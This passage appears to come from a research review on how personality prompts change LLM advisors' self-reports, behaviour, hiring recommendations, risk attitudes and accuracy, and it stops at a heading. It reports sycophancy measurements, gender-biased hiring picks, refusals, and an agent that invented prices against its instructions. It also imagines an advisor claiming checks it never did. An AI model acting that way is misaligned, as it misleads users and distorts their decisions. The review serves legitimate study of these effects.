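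At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. GPT-4o also gives advice in chats about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed it. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better estimate of what the personal conversations added than the 75.6% figure. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to say they had followed high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice.

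The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety and related matters into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. Two to three weeks later there was no difference, so following the advice had not made people better off than the hobby group. Dangerous advice does not explain this, since the researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful and a filter had stopped those from reaching anyone.

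People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, and they rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because the comparison group, which received advice about hobbies, showed the same pattern. People who act on advice may be more ready to make changes, or more eager to give researchers good news.

One weakness of the trial is that people reported their own behaviour and nobody checked it. Another is that a 20-minute conversation is a small event in three weeks of someone's life, so good advice on a narrow matter could have helped without raising a general well-being score. A researcher studying career advice would learn more about whether it worked by asking if the person applied for the job.

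### What a sound test of a trait prompt must measure

A test of a personality prompt needs a suitable comparison. People who rank stocks well after talking to a conscientious advisor might have ranked them just as well with the model's ordinary manner, or with no advisor. The ordinary version should also have a prompt of similar length and detail, because any extra instructions can change a model's behaviour. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, users of a chatbot designed to remember earlier sessions were less willing to act on its advice even on the first day, when it had no earlier sessions to draw on but did have instructions on how to personalise its answers.

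Researchers also have to record what the advisor recommended and which facts it gave. They should take this from the real conversations, because testing the model by itself can give the wrong idea of its advice. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to their LLM, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation with users it suggested less than £40 on average.

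Studies should record users' decisions and confidence before and after the conversation, and some of the advice should be bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* describes appropriate reliance as following AI advice when it is helpful and rejecting it when it is not. Researchers can only observe this if users receive both kinds of advice. In a hypothetical study, half the advice is right, each question has two possible answers, and the advisor always disagrees with the user's first answer. Users of a warm advisor adopt its answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, while users of a plain advisor adopt 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The warm advisor changes users' answers twice as often (80% against 40%), but its users end up with 50% correct answers, compared with 70% for the plain advisor's users.

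Akbulut and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. At the end of the five days, people listed uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an assistant. They believed that each workable idea would earn them money. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the comparison group did, but no more of the impossible ones, a difference that a single count of accepted suggestions would not have shown.

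Researchers should use decision quality as the main outcome, judge it by a standard fixed in advance, and include enough people and items to detect a difference of realistic size. They should also collect user ratings, because a careful advisor does no good if people dislike it and stop using it. For advice that takes time to act on, such as which course to take or whether to see a doctor, researchers should also contact people some weeks later, ask what they did, and check the answers against enrolment or appointment records if people agree to share them.

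## Whether a trait prompt produces the trait it names

Suppose a developer's system prompt tells a model that gives savings advice to be highly conscientious. The developer can check the result in three ways. The first is to give the model a personality questionnaire and see whether it now rates itself as organized and thorough. The second is to show its replies to raters and ask how conscientious the writer seems. The third is to give it a task that requires care, such as adding up a year of bank statements in which one payment appears twice, and count the mistakes.

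People who follow a model's advice need it to get details right, such as those in their bank statements. Researchers, however, have mostly tested trait prompts with questionnaires, as Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Personality Illusion*. The prompts change questionnaire answers a great deal, but their effect on how the model's writing reads depends on the trait and the setting, and they change behaviour only in some tasks.

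### Answers to a questionnaire

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The main questionnaire has 300 statements and gives a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. The models rated each statement without seeing their earlier ratings, so they could not make their answers consistent with them.

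The researchers first checked whether the scores were meaningful by giving each model a second Big Five questionnaire and comparing the results. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.00 for the base Llama 2 70B, which was trained only to continue text. It was 0.82 for the chat version, which was also trained to follow instructions, and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

They then wrote prompts for nine levels of each trait, using 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models that received these prompts, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with an average Spearman's rho of at least 0.80. Rho measures only order, though, and the size of the change varied a lot between models. From the lowest level to the highest, scores moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B,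 but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct.

This is good evidence that larger models understand graded descriptions of personality, but weaker evidence that they take on the personality, because the prompts and the questionnaire overlap. The researchers matched the adjectives to the 30 narrower qualities that the questionnaire measures, and a psychometrician wrote extra adjectives to fill the gaps. If a prompt calls a model extremely talkative and the model then agrees that it is the life of the party, the model may only have recognized that the two descriptions go together.

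### Traits that raters perceive in the text

To test the prompts beyond questionnaires, Serapio-García and colleagues used them to have four models write social media updates. Software that measures personality in text then rated the updates. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on humans. For GPT-4o, the correlation (rho) between the requested level of a trait and its rated level ranged from 0.74 for neuroticism to 0.89 for agreeableness.

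It is easy to show a personality in a status update because the writer is also the subject. When the prompt asked for very low conscientiousness, Flan-PaLM 540B could write updates as someone who avoids responsibility. An advisor answering a question about pensions has fewer chances to show a personality this way.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* comes closer to the advisor's situation. In ten-turn conversations with another LLM, GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. Its prompt specified a high level of one of five traits or mentioned no trait, and specified an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. The researchers generated 20 conversations in English for each of the 54 combinations of role, trait and style, for a total of 1,080, and another 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated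 GPT-5.2's side of each conversation on all five traits.

The table shows the share of variation in the English ratings that each factor accounts for, from 0 to 1. The first two columns of figures come from casual chat with different style instructions. The last two come from conversations in all three roles with no style instruction.

| Rated trait | Chat: trait prompt | Chat: style instruction | Three roles: trait prompt | Three roles: role |
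|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.730 | 0.055 | 0.254 | 0.424 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.065 | 0.638 | 0.134 | 0.171 |
| Extraversion | 0.329 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.245 |
| Agreeableness | 0.095 | 0.454 | 0.053 | 0.077 |
| Neuroticism | 0.731 | 0.072 | 0.926 | 0.031 |

In casual chat, the style instruction accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in perceived conscientiousness as the word "conscientious" and its synonyms did. Some of that came from the emotional style, which made the model seem less conscientious. The rational style also made it seem more conscientious when the prompt named no trait.

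The role GPT-5.2 played also affected the traits it showed. Without any trait prompt, it seemed more conscientious and less open as a salesperson or customer than as a chat partner. As a salesperson, it had a similar overall profile under every trait prompt except neuroticism. An advisor also has a task to perform, so a trait that is obvious in small talk may be much less noticeable in advice.

One explanation for the weak effects is that models already seem conscientious and agreeable, which leaves little room for a prompt to increase either trait. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a questionnaire with no trait prompt. It scored 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 4.27 for agreeableness, but only 2.11 for neuroticism. However, it also scored 4.69 for openness, which responded strongly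 to prompting in GPT-5.2's casual chats, so high starting levels can't be the whole explanation. Prompts for low conscientiousness would have helped test this explanation, but the study of roles and styles prompted only for high levels of traits.

It also had no human raters. When a second LLM rated the English conversations, its scores agreed closely with Gemini's on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but less well on agreeableness (0.50). Users might perceive the personalities differently from both models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which chatbots' self-descriptions differed from the personality people perceived in conversation.

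### Self-reports and behaviour

Han and colleagues tested behaviour directly in 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy by recording whether each model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when shown the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. They also gave the models a persona high in self-regulation, meaning self-control in pursuit of goals, which is close to conscientiousness. With this persona, the models played a gambling game in which they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones.

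The researchers then tested how well each measurement indicated whether the persona was present, using three wordings of the persona. Each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the agreeable persona by roughly 40 to 80, while an additional standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.4. Risk-taking scores did not reliably indicate the self-regulation persona under any of the three wordings.

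The Big Five may be too broad to predict specific actions. Even in people, Kocielnik and colleagues note, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific action rarely exceeds 0.20. In their follow-up with 11 models, they therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about a particular action in a particular setting. For example, a Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious, while the narrower item asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

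Answers to the narrower questions predicted behaviour much better under some conditions. The table gives the average correlation between stated intentions or attitudes and behaviour. "Honesty" here means keeping a steady level of confidence when reviewing an answer.

| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
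| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three gave a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about four. Only one of the three was in the expected direction.

The sycophancy questions describe a policy, and models tended to adopt a policy after evaluating it. This may explain why self-reports predict behavior better when both are in the same conversation. When the questions were in a separate conversation, the models gave similar answers but behaved differently. Implicit bias hardly varied between conversations, so self-reports could predict it, but models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive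 link between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different characters to play. This made the models' self-reports steadier but did not make any model's behaviour match them. The characters were general descriptions of people, not trait prompts. In the main Big Five comparison, the researchers held the persona constant while varying settings such as randomness and the general wording of the system prompt, so the models' trait scores may have varied too little to predict anything. A strong trait prompt could therefore still change behaviour, but the results show that a developer can't confirm such a change by asking the advisor about its personality.

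### Single traits in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Sakai and colleagues changed one trait at a time and observed how the model played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played 100 ten-round games against each of five simple programs. These included one that always cooperated and another, tit-for-tat, that cooperated first and then copied the model's previous move.

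In the main experiment, the prompt gave each model its own questionnaire scores, with one trait changed to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent.

This was often a poor strategy. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Always cooperating earns 30. Yet the models had instructions, reproduced in *Prompts used in the experiments*, to collect as many points as possible in the long run. Here a trait prompt changed behaviour strongly enough to undermine that goal.

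The wording of the prompt makes this less impressive. It describes the least agreeable model as "highly competitive and skeptical" and as putting its own interests first, and the most agreeable as "highly cooperative and trusting", in a game where one of the two moves is named "Cooperate". The descriptions of conscientiousness and openness don't suggest a move so clearly. Sakai and colleagues argue that the models were not just matching words, because they adjusted their play to their opponents. This is fair for the agreeable versions, but the disagreeable GPT-4o and GPT-5 treated every opponent alike.

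Changing the other traits was also less likely to affect behavior. GPT-5's own scores for conscientiousness and openness were already 4.69, and the prompt used the same verbal description for all scores from 4.5 to 5, so raising either trait to 5 changed only the number in the prompt. Lowering conscientiousness to 1 was a larger change, but its effect depended on the model. Against an opponent that always defected, it made GPT-3.5-turbo cooperate less and GPT-4o cooperate more.

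With no personality in its prompt, GPT-5 frequently defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer respond. When the researchers added its own unaltered self-reported personality scores to the prompt, it cooperated almost all the time with the three programs that rewarded or at least allowed cooperation. If the scores had already described how GPT-5 plays, adding them should have made little difference. The prompt also included an instruction to make choices that felt authentic to its profile, which may have contributed to the change.

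Ong and colleagues (2025) used the same game in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, but avoided the problem of wording by adjusting Mistral-Nemo's internal activity instead of its prompt. According to Sakai and colleagues' summary, increasing agreeableness and conscientiousness made the model cooperate more but also made it easier to exploit. So the link between agreeableness and cooperation probably doesn't depend entirely on the word "cooperative" in a prompt.

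The implications for advice are less clear, because a game with two moves is a forced choice, while advice is written freely. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) adjusted personality traits inside Llama 3.3 70B. They could reliably shift which statements about itself the model picked from a list, but had limited influence on what it wrote freely.

### Spillover from one trait to others

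A prompt for one trait may also change others, an effect called spillover. Serapio-García and colleagues saw some spillover in their questionnaires. When a prompt set a single trait, most of the others stayed fairly stable, but conscientiousness and neuroticism changed more than the other untargeted traits.

Han and colleagues found that their persona high in self-regulation was more strongly linked to self-reported conscientiousness than to self-regulation itself. They also report that the persona reduced agreeableness and openness. But they analyzed six scores together, so the result shows that these two were lower than the other scores would suggest, not necessarily lower than without the persona.

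Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover on a larger scale. They scored models on 24 tendencies, including agreeableness, neuroticism, risk-taking and sycophancy, and tried to raise each in turn through system prompts, example answers or two kinds of training. An LLM judge scored the replies to at least 100 test questions for each tendency. The researchers removed questions that measured several tendencies at once, since these would create false spillover. For tendencies A and B, the calculation is

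spillover from A to B = (score on B after raising A) − (score on B before)

with all scores in comparable units. The typical change in an untargeted tendency was about a quarter of the change in the targeted one (a median ratio of 0.27). A prompt that raised its own trait by 2 units would thus move each of the other 23 by about half a unit on average, some up and some down.

For system prompts, the pattern was similar in the two models that received them, with a correlation of 0.83, so a developer might get a rough forecast for one model by testing another. Correlations between human traits are less useful for forecasting. When Hunter and colleagues used them to predict spillover from training on example answers, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the results, and training a model to be cooperative even made it less agreeable.

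Across all the methods, agreeableness tended to rise and fall with care for the user. Sycophancy grouped more closely with narcissism and a liking for risk. This fits the weak link that Han and colleagues found between an agreeable persona and sycophancy, although it doesn't show that agreeable advisors won't be sycophantic. The 24 tendencies did not include extraversion, conscientiousness or openness, so a developer can't use these measurements to predict which other tendencies an extraverted advisor would have.

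### Personas that change several traits at once

Spillover is accidental, but some experiments change several traits on purpose. Takayanagi and colleagues' extroverted advisor differed from their conscientious one on all five traits. Let E, A, O, C and N stand for the effect on users' decisions of moving each trait from low to high, and suppose for simplicity that the effects just add up. The difference between the two advisors is then

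E + A + O − C − N

An experiment with these two advisors measures only the total effect of the differences between them. If users of the extroverted advisor score 0.3 lower, its extraversion might have caused the difference. Or extraversion might have raised scores by 0.1 while the lack of conscientiousness lowered them by 0.4. Adding participants would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

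To separate the effects of different traits, researchers have to vary the traits independently. A well-chosen 16 of the 32 combinations of high and low traits are enough to estimate the effect of each trait and each pair of traits, provided that combinations of three or more have no additional effect. Changing one trait at a time, as Sakai and colleagues did, requires fewer personas but can't show how traits interact.

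With any of these designs, researchers should also rate the advisor's replies on all five traits, because a prompt for one trait may shift others, and a prompt for several traits may barely change some of them. When Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits at once, the prompts controlled the traits less well in every model than when set one at a time. In the small Flan-PaLM 8B, the gap between very low and very high agreeableness shrank from 1.75 points to 0.64.

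### A test of careful work

None of these experiments shows whether the word "conscientious" makes an advisor more careful. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, report that shaping personality affects capabilities, but a model capable of finding an error may not look for it.

A suitable test would use tasks with hidden flaws and an answer key written in advance. The advisor might receive a user's bank statements, two savings offers and a request for a monthly plan. One payment appears twice, an account fee is in a footnote, and the offer with the better interest rate has an early withdrawal penalty that will still apply when the user needs the money. The score is the number of flaws the final plan handles correctly, minus points for false alarms. Otherwise, an advisor could score well by warning about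 everything.

The same tasks would go to versions of the advisor with five different prompts:

| Prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| No personality or style | Measures the model's ordinary care |
| Highly conscientious | Tests the trait prompt |
| Careless and disorganized | Shows whether the trait can affect the work at all |
| Numbered steps and precise wording, with no mention of care | Separates orderly text from careful work |
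| "Check every figure against the documents" | Shows how much care a direct instruction can produce |

All the advisors should have the same length limit. One group of raters would judge how conscientious the original replies seem. Another would count the flaws in the replies after an editor had rewritten them all in one plain style, so that neat formatting could not affect the count. If the advisor can open files or run calculations, the researchers should also record whether it did, because an advisor can write "I have double-checked the total" without checking anything.

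To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an advisor that catches 60% of flaws from one that catches 70%, researchers would need to test each prompt on about 350 independent flaws.

If the trait prompt produces careful work, the conscientious advisor will handle more flaws than both the ordinary advisor and the merely orderly one. If it only makes the text sound careful, raters will find the conscientious advisor more thorough, but it will miss as many duplicated payments as the ordinary one. In that case, the developer should use the direct instruction instead of the adjective if the instruction reduces the errors.

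## How trait prompts change what a model recommends

Tests that compare a model's recommendations under different trait prompts need no users, so researchers can repeat them hundreds of thousands of times. In the largest test, on hiring, the trait prompt changed the recommendation a great deal. In tests on money and medicine, the effects of personality or manner were often smaller or varied in direction between models.

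### Whom to call for an interview

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each one, they told a model that two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, had the same skills and background, and asked which it would call for an interview. They counted a reply that named neither or both as a refusal. About 2% of the advertisements specified a man or a woman. In the rest, the applicants differed only in gender, so there was no correct answer, and a fair model would recommend women about half the time.

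Without a trait prompt, six open models recommended the woman in 1.4% to 87.3% of their answers. Some of this variation had little to do with the jobs. When the researchers reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the question, Ministral's rate of recommending the woman rose from 1.4% to 99.9%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 41% in both orders, so the researchers chose it for the personality test. They gave it ten descriptions written with the P2 method, one for each end of each trait, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism.

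| Description | Woman recommended (% of answers) | Refusals (% of advertisements) | Segregation by occupation (0–100) | Pay gap against women (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 5.9 | about 25 | 9 |
| High openness | 95.4 | low | 32 | 68 |
| Low openness | 26.4 | low | 30 | 89 |
| High conscientiousness | 23.1 | 0.7 | 35 | 61 |
| Low conscientiousness | 47.8 | 26.6 | 4.5 | −1.8 |
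| High extraversion | 43.8 | 0.75 | 28 | 33 |
| Low extraversion | 61.5 | low | 25–26 | 57 |
| High agreeableness | 78.6 | low | 25–26 | 54 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.0 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 36 |
| High emotional stability | 42.9 | low | 25–26 | 55 |
| Low emotional stability | 44.6 | 25.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi give no exact refusal rate for the five descriptions marked "low". To make the versions comparable in the last two columns, they used the model's probabilities to adjust each version until it recommended women for half the jobs. Segregation is 0 if the model recommends men and women for the same mix of occupations and 100 if it never recommends both for the same occupation. The pay gap covers advertisements that stated a salary. A gap of 10 log points means that the jobs recommended for women paid about 10% less, and a gap of 61 means about 46% less.

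Openness and agreeableness had the largest effects on who got the interview, with a difference of almost 70 percentage points between the high and low descriptions of each. Conscientiousness made a difference of 25 points and extraversion 18, while emotional stability made almost none.

The prompts' wording may explain part of the effect of openness. The high description includes the phrase "your views are liberal", and the low one calls the character conservative, so the model may have responded to politics rather than curiosity. In a second test that avoided this wording, the researchers asked the model to choose as each of 99 historical figures would, and separately to rate the figures' personalities. Each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale went with 9.4 percentage points more recommendations for women, and no other trait was reliably linked to these recommendations. But the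 model may also associate the figures it rates as open with liberal causes.

Refusals affect the results for three of the descriptions. Out of every 100 advertisements, the disagreeable version refused about 64, recommended the man for 32 and recommended the woman for 4. Its refusals often cited discrimination, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that they may reflect a principled stance against bias. But 89% of the recommendations it did make favoured the man, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The description also mentions immorality, selfishness and taking advantage of people, which could have triggered the model's safety training. The researchers give a similar explanation for the model's refusals when it was asked to answer as Adolf Hitler (99% refused) or Joseph Stalin (57%).

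The careless and anxious versions refused for other reasons. The careless version replied in one case, "I wouldn't call anyone. Can't be bothered." The anxious version complained of stress. These two also had the least segregation and the smallest pay gaps, but the researchers warn that both versions may have chosen arbitrarily. Tossing a coin for each job would also produce almost no segregation.

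An employer would be most likely to want the conscientious version. It almost always answered, but it recommended women for only 23% of jobs and divided men and women by occupation more than any other version. Some of this may come from having any description at all. Eight of the ten descriptions widened the pay gap, and all ten made the model less likely to follow an employer's stated preference for a man or a woman. The experiment had no neutral description of similar length, so comparing the high and low ends of a trait is more reliable than comparing either end with no description.

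### How much risk to take

The largest changes in investment choices come from prompts that mention risk. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to classify investors. They told the models to answer as a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking individual, and repeated each version 100 times. GPT-4o's average risk score was 11.4 when risk-averse, 21.7 when risk-neutral and 39.0 when risk-seeking, compared with 24.7 when the prompt described only "an individual investor". The other two models changed by similar amounts.

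These prompts assign risk appetites, not Big Five traits, and they come close to stating the answers to the questionnaire. The questions about how long to invest are more informative, because the prompts didn't mention time. As a risk-seeker rather than a risk-averse investor, GPT-4o chose a longer horizon, Gemini chose a much shorter one, and Llama hardly changed its choice. An instruction can therefore have the intended effect on one part of a financial plan and an unpredictable effect on another.

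An early test with the Big Five seemed to show that models could infer an attitude to risk from personality alone. *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (Borman, Pizzato and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 243 investors, one for each combination of low, medium and high levels of the five traits. Each had $1,000 to put into one of five invented companies. Investors took more risk if they were open or extraverted and less if they were conscientious, agreeable or neurotic, which matches research on people. In a short survey about risk, however, the same investors matched that research on only three traits.

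The investors were imitating people, which is different from giving good advice. One company offered an 89% return with a 50% chance of losing everything, so a $1,000 investment would be worth $945 on average. The other four investments also lose money on average. A good advisor would have recommended none of them, but the task required a choice.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), from researchers at the bank NatWest and University College London, measures risk more precisely. They offered GPT-4o a series of gambles and asked for the smallest sum it would accept instead of each one. For a 50% chance of $100, someone indifferent to risk would accept $50, and a cautious person would accept less. The researchers described these answers with a standard model in which a gain of x dollars has the value

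v(x) = x^α

A person is indifferent to risk if α is 1 and cautious if it is below 1. The typical human value is 0.88, which would make the gamble worth 100 × 0.5^(1/0.88), or about $45, before adjusting for how people misjudge probabilities.

Without a trait prompt, GPT-4o was nearly indifferent to risk. The researchers then set each trait to different levels with the adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues. Openness had a correlation of 0.63 with α, which is higher when a model takes more risk for gains. The correlation for extraversion was 0.28. The correlation for conscientiousness was −0.25, which was not statistically significant, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism were close to zero. No prompt made GPT-4o prefer risk in choices about gains.

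Which trait matters most depends on the measure. The researchers conclude that it is openness, but agreeableness had the strongest correlation (−0.68) with their estimates of loss aversion, the extra weight a person gives to a loss compared with an equal gain. A model prompted to be agreeable might therefore give less weight to a client's possible losses when it gives financial advice, although the prompt contains nothing about money.

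Unlike GPT-4o, the older GPT-4-Turbo became more cautious about gains as openness increased. The researchers suspect this was due to the adjectives in the prompts, which included "socially conservative" at low levels of openness and "socially progressive" at high levels. Within each group of levels, more openness generally meant more risk-taking, but the change from one group to the other reversed the overall trend. A developer who had tested a personality on GPT-4-Turbo would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-4o.

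If a developer wants a cautious advisor, asking for caution is more reliable than asking for a personality trait. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Big Five statements moved a fitted measure of risk-taking from 0.07 to 0.92, while statements about risk itself moved it from 0.00 to 1.35. The Big Five statements also had an unintended effect on how the agents learned. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports stable attitudes to risk that vary from model to model even without such prompts.

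In most of these tests, the model chose for itself or for an imaginary investor. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) came closer to real advice by asking four GPT models to recommend portfolios to 1,000 invented clients. They measured which facts about the client best predicted the recommendation. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income carried very little. A client who ticks "aggressive" might get much the same portfolio from a model prompted to be conscientious as from one prompted to be extraverted. This is a guess, because Ross and Lo did not vary the advisor's personality.

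### When to send a patient to hospital

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested roles and manners rather than Big Five traits, but its results suggest how a personality could affect medical advice. Five medical models used each patient's details to recommend staying at home, seeking routine care or going to an emergency department. The cases were 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with more routine complaints. One sentence in the system prompt set the persona, such as an emergency physician or nurse.

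The medical personas raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones. Models given these personas also recommended emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in one model, which could explain both results. If most of the suspected strokes were emergencies and most of the routine complaints were not, recommending emergency care more often would raise accuracy on the strokes and lower it on the routine complaints, even if the model were no better at identifying who needed it.

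The researchers also compared a "bold" emergency physician with a "cautious" one. Caution is part of conscientiousness, so this comparison is the most relevant to trait prompts. In one model, the cautious version sent 72% of patients to emergency care and the bold version 69%. In another, the cautious version sent 85% and the bold version 87%. Yet in a separate task, when other LLMs compared the two physicians' replies to patients' questions, they judged the cautious one safer. A developer who relied on such judgments could think the prompt had made the triage safer when it had only made the replies sound safer.

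### Whether a conscientious prompt improves accuracy

Questions with correct answers allow a more direct test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG5-CHAT* that models reason better with high conscientiousness and agreeableness and with low extraversion and neuroticism. This finding is mainly about training. The researchers built a set of 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker shows a high or low level of one trait, and trained Llama 3 70B on them. They also tested the model without this training, using trait prompts alone.

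The table shows average scores on tests of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning, and of avoiding common falsehoods. The model scored 54.5 with neither a trait prompt nor the extra training. The trained versions also received a prompt that named the trait, so their scores reflect both the training and the prompt.

| Trait | Prompt only, high | Prompt only, low | Trained, high | Trained, low |
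|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 | 53.7 | 60.5 | 58.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 | 41.9 | 60.9 | 56.9 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 | 49.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 57.2 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 61.2 |

Prompting the model to be conscientious generally gave better results than prompting it to be careless, but it lowered scores in all five areas compared with using no trait prompt. In general reasoning, the model scored 36.2 with the conscientious prompt, 42.6 with the careless prompt and 54.0 with no trait prompt. The advantage of low extraversion also disappeared with prompting.

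All ten trained versions beat the original model, including the one trained to be careless, so much of the improvement came from the training itself rather than the trait. With a second training method, which taught the model to prefer one reply over its opposite, the conscientious version scored 53.1, slightly below the original. Training a model to have a particular personality can also reduce accuracy, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with warmth.

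In commonsense reasoning, the original model scored 53.7, but it scored about 70 when prompted for either high or low openness. Opposite personalities are unlikely to have improved its common sense equally, so the prompts may have changed how it handled the format of the questions. Something similar could have lowered the conscientious version's scores. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer models that reason at length before they answer might respond differently.

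Telling a model that it is an expert can also make its answers less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered scores in all four subject areas of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, though shorter personas lowered them less. The researchers suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

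Expert personas did better on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers. Long personas raised scores in five of its eight categories, including extracting information from a text (+0.65) and science (+0.60), but lowered them in coding (−0.65), the humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). An expert persona may therefore make an AI advisor better at summarizing a pension document but worse at recalling a tax rule.

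People can still think that an agent with a desirable personality does its job better. In *Enabling Trait-based Personality Simulation in Conversational LLM Agents* (Njifenjou, Sucal et al., 2025), nine volunteers played customers of a French telephone company and talked to agents run on Llama 3.1 8B. The "good" agent was high in every trait except neuroticism, the "bad" agent was the reverse, and the "moderate" agent was near the middle on all five. Across 60 conversations, the volunteers rated the good agent's efficiency at 4.32 out of 5, the bad agent's at 3.11 and the moderate agent's at 4.44.

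The prompts made this result likely because they described an agent low in conscientiousness as unreliable and prone to missing details, and a highly extraverted one as someone who chats too long to solve problems efficiently. The ratings also measure the volunteers' impressions, not whether the agent solved anything. In one published conversation, the volunteer gave the "good" agent 4 out of 5 for efficiency. That agent had quoted a normal price and a special offer for Netflix, although its instructions contained no prices and prohibited inventing products.

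### From the model's answer to the user's decision

A changed recommendation affects candidates only if recruiters act on it. Suppose recruiters follow the model's advice for 30% of jobs and otherwise choose men and women equally often. Women would get 47% of the interviews with no trait prompt and 42% with the conscientious prompt. Their share of interviews would fall by about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 points in the model's recommendations. If recruiters always followed the advice, women's share of interviews would fall by the full 18 points. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's experiment can't show how often recruiters would follow the advice, or what they would do when the model refused to choose.

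The recommendation may also change once a user joins the discussion, as it did in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment. A trait could matter more in a long discussion, where an agreeable advisor has several chances to give in to the user. It could also matter less, because the facts the user provides may outweigh the prompt.

Most of these tests also recorded only the final choice, so they would miss an advisor that recommended the same shares but left out the drawbacks, as Takayanagi and colleagues' extroverted advisor tended to do. The tests don't show whether users would notice a slant, either. A recruiter who sees a woman recommended for 95 jobs out of 100 could become suspicious, but someone who asks once about their savings has no other answers to compare.

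## The experiment with extroverted and conscientious financial advisors

In a study presented in 2025 at SIGIR, a leading conference on search and recommendation systems, Takayanagi and colleagues tested whether an advisor's personality affects the decisions people make with its help. They gave two LLM advisors opposite personalities, had the same people consult both, and compared each person's ranking of four stocks with an expert's. On average, people ranked the stocks slightly worse with the extroverted advisor, though this difference could easily be due to chance. They were still more eager to use that advisor again, and the evidence for this is fairly good.

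### The investors and the expert rankings

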